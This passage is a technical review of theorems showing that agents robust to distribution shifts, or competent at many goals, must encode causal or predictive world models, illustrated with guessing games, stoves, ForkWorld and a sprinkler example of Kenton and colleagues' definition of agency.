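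As in the causal hierarchy theorem, "almost all" means all models except a set of zero volume. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which a variable influences the utility without changing the average utility, for example by changing only the spread of another variable around a fixed mean.

A small example shows the main idea of the proof. The environment has two variables, X and Y, each 0 or 1, and the agent scores 1 for guessing Y correctly without observing either variable. An experimenter knows the scoring rule but not the environment's probabilities. She tells the agent that an intervention will set X to 1 with probability q, leaving Y to respond, and will otherwise set Y to 0. Let p be the unknown P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). A guess of 1 is right with probability qp, and a guess of 0 with probability 1 − qp. The best guess therefore changes from 0 to 1 as qp rises past 0.5.

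If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter can thus infer the agent's probability from its behaviour, without the agent stating it. To estimate the value of q at which the agent switches, the experimenter draws q at random between 0 and 1 many times and calculates the share of draws on which the agent guesses 0.

For other scoring rules, the switch lies at

q* = 1 / (1 − Δ₁/Δ₀),

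where Δ₀ is the advantage of guessing 0 over guessing 1 when somebody forces Y to 0, and Δ₁ is the same advantage under do(X = 1). In the example Δ₀ = 1 and Δ₁ = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which gives 1/1.6 = 0.625. The experimenter knows Δ₀ from the scoring rule and q* from the agent, so she can solve for Δ₁ and from it obtain the probability. Domain dependence matters here because it guarantees that some forced outcome will make the agent change its decision.

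Two further experiments complete the model:

| With probability q | Otherwise | Agent switches at | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody sets X to 1 | Somebody forces Y to 0 | 0.625 | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) = 0.8 |
| Somebody sets X to 0 | Somebody forces Y to 1 | 0.714 | P(Y = 0 given do(X = 0)) = 0.7 |
| Nobody interferes | Somebody forces Y to 0 | 0.833 | P(Y = 1) = 0.6 |

Y = 1 with probability 0.8 when X is set to 1, and with probability 0.3 when X is set to 0, so X is a cause of Y. Since the graph has no loops, Y is not a cause of X. Because P(Y = 1) = 0.6 = 0.8 × P(X = 1) + 0.3 × P(X = 0), X must be 1 with probability 0.6. The experimenter now has the whole causal model, including the distribution of X, which the agent neither saw nor guessed. If both interventions on X had led to the same probability, she would have concluded that X does not affect Y, and she could not have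 used the theorem to learn anything else about X.

The full proof repeats these steps on larger graphs, starting with the variables that enter the utility function and working back to their causes. To find the parents of a variable, the experimenter fixes all the variables outside the chain that leads from it to the utility and then alters them one at a time. Those that change the variable's probabilities are its parents. If the variable has more than two values, a local intervention merges all but one of them, so each step has only one unknown to solve for. For a variable like the lamp, which matters only because the agent sees it, the experimenter hides everything else.

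### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is optimal, so Theorem 2 allows some regret. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every change, its policies determine an approximate causal model whose probabilities satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ).

The error bound γ(δ) is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

In the guessing game, an agent with regret up to 0.1 may give the worse answer whenever the two answers' expected scores differ by no more than 0.1. The difference is 1 − 1.6q, so the agent may switch answers at any q from 0.5625 to 0.6875. In general, the switch lies between q*(1 − δ/Δ₀) and q*(1 + δ/Δ₀), where δ is the maximum regret and Δ₀ is the difference at q = 0. The experimenter's estimate of the probability then lies between 0.5/0.6875 = 0.73 and 0.5/0.5625 = 0.89, while the true value is 0.8. If the agent's regret is at most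 0.05, the estimate lies between 0.76 and 0.84, a range about half as wide. This assumes that the agent makes one definite guess for each q rather than guessing at random.

An experimenter who knows the regret bound can also tell which arrows to trust. With a regret of 0.1, she can place P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) above 0.65 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) below 0.43, even in the worst case. These ranges don't overlap, so she can be certain of the arrow from X to Y. If the true probabilities were 0.8 and 0.75, the agent could switch at 0.65 in both experiments, so she couldn't tell them apart and would have to leave the arrow out. The approximate model therefore never contains a false causal link, though it can lack weak ones.

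If an agent's regret is large enough, nothing about the causal model can be recovered from its guesses. For example, an agent that tosses a coin for each guess is never more than 0.5 below the best score, but its guesses carry no information about X or Y.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a decision between two options and two hidden two-valued variables. They drew the joint distribution, the direction of the causal arrow between the variables and the utility function at random. Their simulated agent chose the better option unless the worse one was within the regret bound, in which case it chose at random. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before the shift, the method still found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. Errors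 appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret. In a few cases, sampling error led the method to produce impossible probabilities, which they replaced with a random guess.

The simulation is a good test of the method for inferring a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't provide evidence that training produces such agents, because the researchers computed the agent's decisions from the true model.

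### From the model back to good decisions

Theorem 3 is the converse. Given the true causal model, one can compute the best policy after any soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the environment variables. If every probability in the model is off by at most a small amount ε, the resulting regret grows in proportion to ε. The exact version was already well known, and uses a simple calculation that replaces the conditional distributions that have changed, computes each option's expected utility and chooses the highest. Under the stated assumptions, an approximately correct causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for low regret under all local interventions.

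The words "for any utility" connect robustness with the pursuit of new goals. In the guessing game, the scoring might change to 3 points for a correct guess of 1 and 1 point for a correct guess of 0. After do(X = 0), the best guess under the old scoring was 0, because Y = 1 has a probability of only 0.3. Under the new scoring the best guess is 1, which earns 0.9 points on average, while 0 earns 0.7. The agent's choices under the old scoring contain all the information needed to work this out. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that this could explain why training on a narrow objective sometimes leads to general competence. An agent rewarded across many environments has an incentive to learn a causal model, which it could then use for tasks it wasn't trained on. But a policy for the old scoring does not turn into one for the new scoring by itself, even though it contains the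 information needed to derive one.

Theorem 1 also complements the older causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observations almost never determine the effects of all interventions. By Theorem 1, optimal decisions across enough changes almost always determine these effects. This is surprising because each decision depends only on how a change affects one quantity, the expected utility. The causal hierarchy theorem does not imply Theorem 1, because it concerns learners trying to answer every causal question, while a robust agent only has to decide well and may have learned from experiments.

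### Agents whose actions change the environment

The assumption of an unmediated decision excludes most of what people mean by agents. It allows classifiers and forecasters but excludes the kitchen robot, because turning a knob changes the burner, which boils the water. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could drop the assumption, since its main role was to simplify the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of their environment, even when their actions affect it.

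They turn the proof into an algorithm called LearnCID, which queries an optimal agent much as the experimenter does. In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop paper on the same research, Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate it with an agent that scores 1 if its decision matches a variable A. The decision also affects another variable, B, which may in turn affect A, so the agent's guess can change the correct answer. LearnCID prevents this by fixing B. With B held at 0, the calculation is the same as in the guessing game. The agent switches at 5/7, so A = 0 has probability 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7. In *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, an earlier short version, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) repeat the steps with B held at 1 and get 0.1. Because the two probabilities differ, B must be a cause of A.

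The algorithm recovers the missing arrows and the conditional probabilities of every environment variable that the decision does not directly affect. It does not recover the agent's direct influence on its surroundings. In the workshop paper, the user has to supply the conditional probabilities of the variables that the decision directly affects, as well as all the arrows within the decision's Markov blanket (its parents, its children and the children's other parents).

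The task determines how much this leaves LearnCID to discover. The workshop paper describes an agent that knows the month and controls a sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and rain and the sprinkler affect whether the grass is wet. All these variables belong to the Markov blanket of the decision, so the user would have to supply every arrow, as well as how the sprinkler and rain affect the grass. LearnCID would only have to find how often each month occurs and how likely rain is in each month.

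LearnCID also requires that no decision be best for every setting of the other variables in the utility function, and many ordinary actions fail this requirement. If the sprinkler agent gets 1 point for wet grass and loses 0.2 points for running the sprinkler, it scores higher with the sprinkler off whether the grass is wet or dry. Its only reason to turn the sprinkler on is that this makes the grass wet. A kitchen robot that loses points for using gas has the same problem. If the robot's score depends only on whether the water boils, it violates a different condition, that the decision enters the utility function directly. The conditions, as the workshop paper states them, therefore suit tasks in which the action itself counts towards the score, such as a guess that has to match, better than tasks in which actions matter only through their effects.

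The extension covers groups of agents. The user treats the decisions of all agents but one as environment variables with known policies, and queries the remaining agent. If that agent is robust, the user can infer the complete causal model from its choices and then derive optimal policies for the others. In an example with two cooperating agents, one observes a variable Z. The other's choices show that Z does not affect their shared score, so the first agent can ignore it.

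Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply their results to partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step and sees only part of the state of its environment. They represent a POMDP as an influence diagram with a decision and a utility for every time step. Like Theorem 1, these results are about optimal agents. In the short version, Ceriscioli and Mohan described the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress.

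### How far the argument reaches

The agent in these theorems knows which variable has changed and how, while a real robot usually notices only that something is wrong. Richens and Everitt compare their agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but must work out how it has affected the patients' diseases and symptoms without experimenting on them.

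They reply that coping with known changes is strictly easier than coping with unknown ones, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. An agent that does well without being told about the change would do equally well if it were told and ignored the information, so the theorem applies to it. The same argument covers an agent that first infers the change from its observations, provided its regret stays low.

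This reply is logically sound, but few uninformed agents can meet the condition. In the guessing game, somebody may force Y to 0 or to 1. An agent that sees nothing and receives no message has to make the same guess in both cases, however much causal knowledge it has, so its regret is 1 in one of them. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about agents that can't detect what has changed, including ones that most people would call fairly robust because they cope imperfectly but well enough.

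Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, consider how an agent might work out for itself what has changed. Their example is a delivery rover that moves from a temperate city to a place with different friction and visibility. The rover starts with a causal model and, after every action and observation, updates a joint belief b(s, σ) about the state s of its surroundings and the change σ that has affected them. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of a plan remains piecewise linear and convex in this belief, a property that standard POMDP planning methods rely on.

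Observation may still not show which change has occurred. If a fair coin now lands heads three times in four, somebody may have arranged for half the tails to become heads, or for all the tails to become heads and half the heads to become tails. The difference matters once something else changes. If the coin is replaced with one that would otherwise land heads 90% of the time, the first arrangement gives 95% heads and the second 55%.

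Another objection is that the theorems require robustness to an enormous range of changes. A variable with two values allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping the values, fixing it at 0 or fixing it at 1. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰, or more than a million, combinations, even without counting mixtures of them. No trained system has demonstrated low regret over such a set, and people probably couldn't either. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this limitation, but expect agents robust to fewer changes to still have some causal knowledge, though a less complete model.

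The more kinds of change an agent handles well, and the lower its regret, the more of the causal model its policy determines. In the guessing game, if the agent faces only do(X = 1), with no mixing, a correct guess of 1 shows only that the probability exceeds 0.5. If it also faces mixtures with q = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and correctly guesses 0 at the lower two and 1 at the higher two, the probability must lie between 0.71 and 0.83. Its choices still reveal nothing about what would happen if X were set to 0, unless it faces that change too. If the set of changes is narrow enough, one fixed rule may be best for all of them, and a predictor that ignores causes can then be perfectly robust to those changes.

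The experimenter, not the agent, reconstructs the model. She chooses the variables, knows the utility function and does the algebra. Richens and Everitt describe the agent's policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and their proof supports only that claim. An agent that looked up the right decision for every change in a huge table would satisfy the theorem without any causal reasoning. Similarly, economists can infer a utility function from a person's consistent choices even if the person has never calculated one. Since the number of possible mixtures is unlimited, a system of realistic size would have to store its answers in some compressed form, and a causal model is a natural candidate. But the theorems do not prove that the system uses one, or that researchers would find a component inside it that represents X, Y and the arrow between them.

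Of the four senses of "necessary", the theorems therefore support the informational one. They give engineers no reason to build in a causal component, and they don't establish that ordinary training will produce the information. They do show that an algorithm can learn robust policies from data only if the data, together with the algorithm's assumptions, identify the causal model. Records of the two stoves under normal use are not enough. But if somebody keeps the burner lit with a match, the robot can tell the stoves apart just from how often the lamp glows, so even a partial view of a changed environment can reveal the direction of causation.

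## Why achieving many goals requires a predictive model

The best-known argument that a competent agent must have a model of its surroundings is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They argued that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the system it controls part for part. This result is much weaker than the title suggests. A 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues, about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment, comes closer to what many readers took the good regulator theorem to prove.

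### The good regulator theorem

The older theorem has three variables: the state of a system, the action of a regulator, and an outcome that depends on both. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains that the regulator aims to minimise the outcome's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose the weather would leave an unheated room at 0, 10 or 20 °C, and a thermostat that senses the weather can add any number of degrees. If it adds 20, 10 and 0 degrees respectively, the room is always at 20 °C and the entropy is zero. Each kind of weather has its own heating level, and in this sense the thermostat is a model of the weather.

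Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that this covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". In a room with two equally powerful heaters, a thermostat that picks one at random holds the temperature as well as one that always uses the same heater, but the theorem does not apply to the random thermostat.

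The match can also be trivial. In a cellar that is always at 12 °C, the best thermostat never switches on the heater, and Richens and colleagues note that even such a constant rule counts as a model under the theorem. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, as a commenter objected on John Wentworth's online post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). A thermostat that holds the room at exactly 40 °C scores as well as one that holds it at 20 °C. Wentworth himself calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics, because "making a model" normally means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from some information about them.

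Virgo and colleagues prove instead that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This result applies to every good regulator, but the beliefs may be trivial. They also treat the model as part of a stance the observer can choose to take, not as a property of the agent alone. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, aim for a model that anyone can check against the real environment.

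### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, with probabilities that never change, and the agent always sees the full state. The agent can also get from any state to any other. For example, a kitchen that a robot could burn down would not meet this last condition.

A simple goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. Sequences can also be joined by "or" as alternatives, and the depth of the combined goal is that of its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. The two possible orders are alternative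 sequences, each of depth 3.

The theorem applies to agents that stay within a failure rate δ for all goals up to some depth n. With δ = 0.5, for example, if the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.6, an agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.3. The agents can have any architecture and training, but Richens and colleagues assume they never act at random.

### Reading a probability from a choice

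Suppose that turning the knob lights the burner with probability 0.7, and an experimenter wants to infer this probability from the robot's choices. She gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: raise its arm and then light the burner at most k times in ten tries at the knob, or lower its arm and then light the burner more than k times in ten tries. Between tries the robot can take as long as it likes to turn off the gas and return to the knob, but it has to turn the knob ten times and cannot influence how often the burner lights. The only choice that affects its chance of success is whether to raise or lower its arm at the start, which commits it to one of the alternatives.

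The binomial distribution gives the chances of success:

| k | At most k successes in 10 | More than k successes in 10 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A competent robot therefore changes its choice when k goes from 6 to 7. The experimenter takes the first k at which the robot chooses "at most k" and divides it by the number of tries, which gives 7/10 = 0.7. She needs to see only the robot's first move for each k, so she can stop it before it touches the knob.

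Ten tries give only a coarse estimate, because the robot would switch at the same place for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. If each goal involves 100 tries, the robot switches at k = 70, so the probability must lie between 0.694 and 0.704.

Mistakes widen the range of possible estimates. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. In the table, this allows either choice at k = 6 and k = 7, but not at k = 5 or k = 8. So the robot may first choose "at most k" at 6, 7 or 8, which gives the experimenter an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

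To recover the whole world model, she repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. Richens and colleagues prove that her estimate P̂ of each transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the goal depth. At P = 0.7 and with no failures, the bound is 0.22 for n = 10 and 0.07 for n = 100. With a failure rate of 0.5 it is 0.09 for n = 100.

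A goal with m tries has depth n = 2m + 1, because each try takes two sub-goals (one to get back to the knob and turn it, and one for the result) and the first move adds one more. With no failures, the bound is 0.14 for ten tries (depth 21) and 0.05 for 100 tries (depth 201).

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 1,000 meets about the same bound as an agent that always achieves the best possible rate on goals up to depth 100. An agent that is competent at long-range goals therefore needs accurate information, even if it often fails.

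The experimenter mainly misses rare events. Suppose the burner flares up dangerously once in 100 turns of the knob. In 49 tries, which make a goal of depth 99, the most likely number of flare-ups is zero, with probability 0.61. An optimal robot would therefore make the same choices as if flare-ups were impossible, and the experimenter would estimate their probability as zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with a limited horizon need only a sparse world model that covers the more common transitions.

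### Why one-step goals are not enough

An agent doesn't need a predictive model if all its goals have to come true on the next step. Suppose the left knob lights the burner with probability 0.7 and the right knob with probability 0.4. A robot that always turns the left knob is optimal, and it would still be optimal if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01. Its choices may show that the left knob is at least as good as the right one, but they don't bound either probability.

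Richens and colleagues prove that, in every environment that meets their assumptions, an optimal one-step policy does not determine the transition probabilities. The same policy would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and in that world a given transition could have any probability from 0 to 1. A one-step agent needs only a ranking of actions, but an agent with longer goals must sometimes judge whether six successes in ten attempts are more likely than eight, and a ranking does not contain that information.

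### Testing the method on imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action has at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then queried them with goals of different depths. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were as follows:

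| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

For comparison, if an action has five equally likely results, each has probability 0.2, so an average error of 0.17 is very large and one of 0.03 is fairly small.

Deeper queries reduced the error up to a depth of about 50 but made very little difference after that. Some error probably remained because the agents had not learned the true probabilities exactly. Better-trained agents could handle deeper goals while keeping their average failure rate at 0.04, and the error fell roughly as the inverse square root of the depth they could handle, as in the theorem.

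All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method worked anyway because their average failure rate was low. This is encouraging for using the method on real systems, which tend to be good at most tasks and very bad at a few.

But the agents were model-based. Each learned a world model from its training steps and planned with it, and the experimenters' algorithm recovered that model from the agent's choices alone. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can extract a model known to be there, but it does not test whether model-free agents, the ones in dispute, contain one.

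### What the theorem supports

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a world model and a policy. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case, deriving a world model from a policy and a goal. Their argument also works for an agent with false beliefs. If one assumes that the agent does well according to its own model, rather than in reality, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors.

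They conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents" and that the result favours architectures with an explicit world model. The first claim holds in the sense that a model-free system that achieved enough of these goals would have the transition probabilities encoded in its policy. The second claim does not follow from the theorem, because such a system would have acquired this information without an explicit model. Their other reasons for explicit models, such as faster learning and easier planning, are practical. They also state that the theorem does not show whether an agent uses the model to plan.

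The proof is limited in two ways. First, it covers only agents that are competent from the start. The robot's first move commits it to a choice, so it cannot practise with the knob before choosing. A robot that learns quickly but knows nothing about a new kitchen does not meet the condition until it has learned. Second, the agent has to be good at goals that are bets on how often something will happen, which people would rarely give a kitchen robot. The proof needs only a small set of these goals, not every goal up to depth n, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also work.

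Real agents are also much better in some areas than in others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) therefore replaces the single failure rate for all goals with a separate measure of competence for each transition, based only on the goals that test it. It also considers low failure rates at small depths, because we can learn little about a real agent from a guarantee that becomes useful only at enormous depths. This approach might show that a robot has accurate information about the knobs it uses every day and none about the oven.

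### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the full state.

If the agent may act at random, its failure rate must be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds with probability 0.5 whatever k is, since exactly one of the two will happen. The best policy can't do better than 1, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these goals is never more than 0.5, and its choices contain no information. Below 0.5, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the odds are uneven enough. The experimenter then looks for the k at which the agent's preference changes from one to the other. Cifuentes proves that her error is at most

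√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, with L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ),

where m is the number of tries. For P = 0.7 and 100 tries, this is 0.07 with no failures and 0.11 with a failure rate of 0.4. The corresponding bounds for an agent that does not randomise are 0.05 and 0.06. Randomising thus lets an agent get by with somewhat less precise information, but not with none.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The either-or goal for ten tries covers all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, but two sequences are enough if one is all successes and the other all failures. With P = 0.7, an optimal agent would rather attempt 16 successes in a row than five failures, but would rather attempt five failures than 17 successes. These two choices place P between 0.692 and 0.701. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. The goals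 are simpler to state, but the agent must compare the probabilities of unlikely events precisely. In this example, they are 0.0033 for 16 successes, 0.0024 for five failures and 0.0023 for 17 successes.

The same bound holds for hidden states, even if all states look alike to the agent and it never knows where it is. Because the test goals have no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the knob and turn it as often as the goal requires. Wandering is therefore an optimal way to carry out the goal. The first move is again the only decision that matters, and the agent has to know the odds to make it well.

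Cifuentes explains that this result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, and every state looked the same to it, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false. The theorem thus extends to agents with poor senses only if someone else, who can see the true states, sets and judges the goals.

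### What an agent must remember

In all these theorems the agent knows which task or change it faces. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that pursues different goals in different environments, but is given only the goal and has to work out the environment from its own experience. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes generalist agents in the same way, and notes that past events can remain useful even to an agent that sees the full physical state, because they help it identify how the environment works.

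The first theorem of Yamin and colleagues concerns two environments in which every good policy passes through the same state but has to act differently there. Since the agent sees the same thing in both cases, only its memory can make it act differently. If the agent is close enough to optimal in both environments, its memory on reaching that state must differ between them. Measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, the difference is at least

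1 − 2ε/(ργᵗg),

if the agent reaches the state after t steps in both environments. Here ε is the most that the agent loses compared with the best policy, ρ is the lowest probability with which a good policy reaches the state, g is the cost of a wrong action there, and γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. Suppose the agent is certain to reach the state after ten steps, a wrong action costs 0.5, γ is 0.99 and the agent loses at most 0.05. The distance is then at least 0.78. If both environments are equally common, somebody who saw only the agent's memory could tell which one it was in at least 89% of the time.

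An agent's memory need not record differences that do not affect what the agent should do. For example, a robot can forget which of two kitchens it is in if the same actions are good in both, even if the kitchens have differently coloured tiles or burners of different reliability. The theorem therefore does not show that memory holds a full world model.

A second theorem gets closer to that conclusion by making a stronger assumption, that the memory is good enough to predict the values of a set of probe goals whose rewards depend on the next state. The next-state probabilities can then be decoded from memory, with an error that depends on how well the memory predicts these values and how well the probe goals distinguish between next states. The theorem assumes most of what it concludes, because predicting the reward for such a goal amounts to predicting the next state.

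Yamin and colleagues illustrate both theorems with ForkWorld, a grid in which a corridor leads to a T-junction. The agent knows whether its goal lies at the end of the upper or the lower arm. In half the conditions, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent has to discover this by trying them. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and each step deducts 0.01. After training, they fitted a simple classifier to each agent's internal state at the junction to test whether that state encoded the control setting. They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next position from its internal state and action, and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the most common result.

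| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy of classifier on return visits | Decoder error (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Short history of states and actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent network, states only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent network, states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
| No memory, but told the setting | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 (0.50) |
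| Recurrent network, told the setting | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 (0.52) |

An agent without memory could reach 0.50 by always committing to one arm. The trained one did worse because it often dithered at the junction, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to contradictory training signals. On the first visit to the junction, the classifier did no better than chance for any agent that had not been told the setting, because nothing in the corridor indicates it. Once an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the classifier could almost always identify the setting from the agent's internal state.

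The figures support the general idea, but agents with more decodable information did not always succeed more often. Among the agents that had to discover the setting, the one with the short history succeeded most often, yet its decoder improved on the baseline by only 30%, compared with 63% for the recurrent network that saw only states. The recurrent network also reached only 0.78 when told the setting, so its failures must be due at least partly to training rather than missing information.

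ForkWorld also does not quite meet the conditions of the first theorem, which compares the agent with a policy that is given the setting from the start. An agent that has to discover the setting loses a couple of moves whenever its first guess is wrong, and in ForkWorld a wrong action has no other penalty. No agent can have distinct memories for different settings on its first arrival, so the theorem implies that no uninformed agent can be close enough to optimal there. The return visits show that trained agents store the setting once they have evidence of it, which is a weaker finding.

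### Why new environments require more knowledge than new goals

Richens and colleagues combine their 2025 theorem with the 2024 theorem on distribution shifts and conclude that domain generalisation requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than task generalisation. The extra knowledge concerns variables that change at the same time.

In the first of the two stoves that look alike to an observer, the burner controls the lamp, and in the second, the lamp controls the burner. Suppose the robot turns the knob and the burner and lamp both settle before it next looks. On both stoves, the burner and lamp are then each on half the time and match 90% of the time. Because the transition probabilities are the same, the same policy is best on both stoves for every goal, from lighting the burner three times in a row to getting the lamp to glow without a flame, and the robot doesn't need to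 know which stove it has.

Now somebody removes the bulb and tells the robot. The first stove's burner still lights half the time. The second stove's burner lights only 10% of the time, as it did before whenever the lamp stayed dark. If the robot can also use an electric kettle that works 30% of the time, it should use the stove in the first kitchen and the kettle in the second. A robot that does the same in both kitchens has a regret of 0.2 in one of them. The world model that was sufficient for every goal does not contain the information the robot needs to make this choice.

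An agent with a complete causal model has the information it needs to plan for any goal, because it can calculate the transition probabilities from the model. Handling every change covered by the theorem on shifts therefore requires at least as much information as achieving every goal, but handling only some of those changes may require less. For example, a robot that copes only with a missing bulb may know far less about its stove than one that can achieve a thousand different goals with it. An agent may also have enough information for a new goal and still plan badly.

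A world model contains some causal knowledge. It predicts the effects of the agent's own actions, which are interventions. Because it covers every state, it also predicts what will happen if somebody turns off the burner between two steps. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge their agents need. This depends partly on how often the agent observes its environment. If the robot checked the stove often enough to see whether the flame or the lamp came on first, the two stoves would have different transition probabilities, and a robot that could achieve enough goals would have to know which stove it had.

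## How goal-directed behaviour is defined and measured

The theorems about changed environments and many-step goals assume an agent that already performs well, as measured by regret or failure rate. But good performance does not show that a system has a goal. A rock that happens to fit a water pipe exactly blocks it as well as any device could, so its regret at that task is zero, but nobody would call the rock goal-directed. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to argue that a definition of agents has to cover what a system would do if the world were different, as well as what it does.

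### Acting for reasons

Much of the formal work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Ascribing this belief to bears helps us predict what they will do as the climate changes.

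Dennett's other idea is that agents are "moved by reasons", meaning that they act as they do because of the outcomes they expect. Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

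### The test on a garden sprinkler

An online post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues for the Causal Incentives Working Group illustrates the definition with Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler to keep his grass green. The full test by Kenton and colleagues also needs a variable for soil moisture, so the causal graph runs from the sprinkler to soil moisture to grass colour.

The tester adds a mechanism node for each variable, which stands for the rule that sets it. For the sprinkler, this is Mr Jones's watering policy. For the soil, it is the way moisture depends on the sprinkler, and for the grass, the way colour depends on moisture. She then changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the watering policy changes. Suppose Mr Jones leaves the sprinkler off whenever it makes no difference to the grass:

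| Change that Mr Jones knows about | His response | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A new variety of grass stays green without water | He stops watering | His policy depends on how the grass responds to moisture |
| A blocked nozzle keeps the water off the soil | He stops watering | His policy depends on how the sprinkler affects the soil |
| With artificial turf in place, somebody blocks or clears the nozzle | None | He cares about moisture only as a means to green grass |
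| With the sprinkler cut off from the water mains, somebody changes the variety of grass | None | He responds to the grass only because the sprinkler can affect it |

The tester concludes that the sprinkler is a decision, the colour of the grass is the goal, and the moisture is neither. If Mr Jones had kept responding to the nozzle after the turf was in place, moisture would have been a goal in its own right.

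Mr Jones has to know about each change, or have time to learn about it from repeated trials. If somebody replaced the grass overnight without telling him, he would go on watering, but this would not show that he lacks a goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly, but only if agents always choose the best policy, break ties in a fixed order, and meet several other conditions. For example, if Mr and Mrs Jones share one goal and each control a sprinkler, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent.

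The result also depends on which variables the tester includes. If she leaves out the colour of the grass, the procedure labels moisture as the goal.

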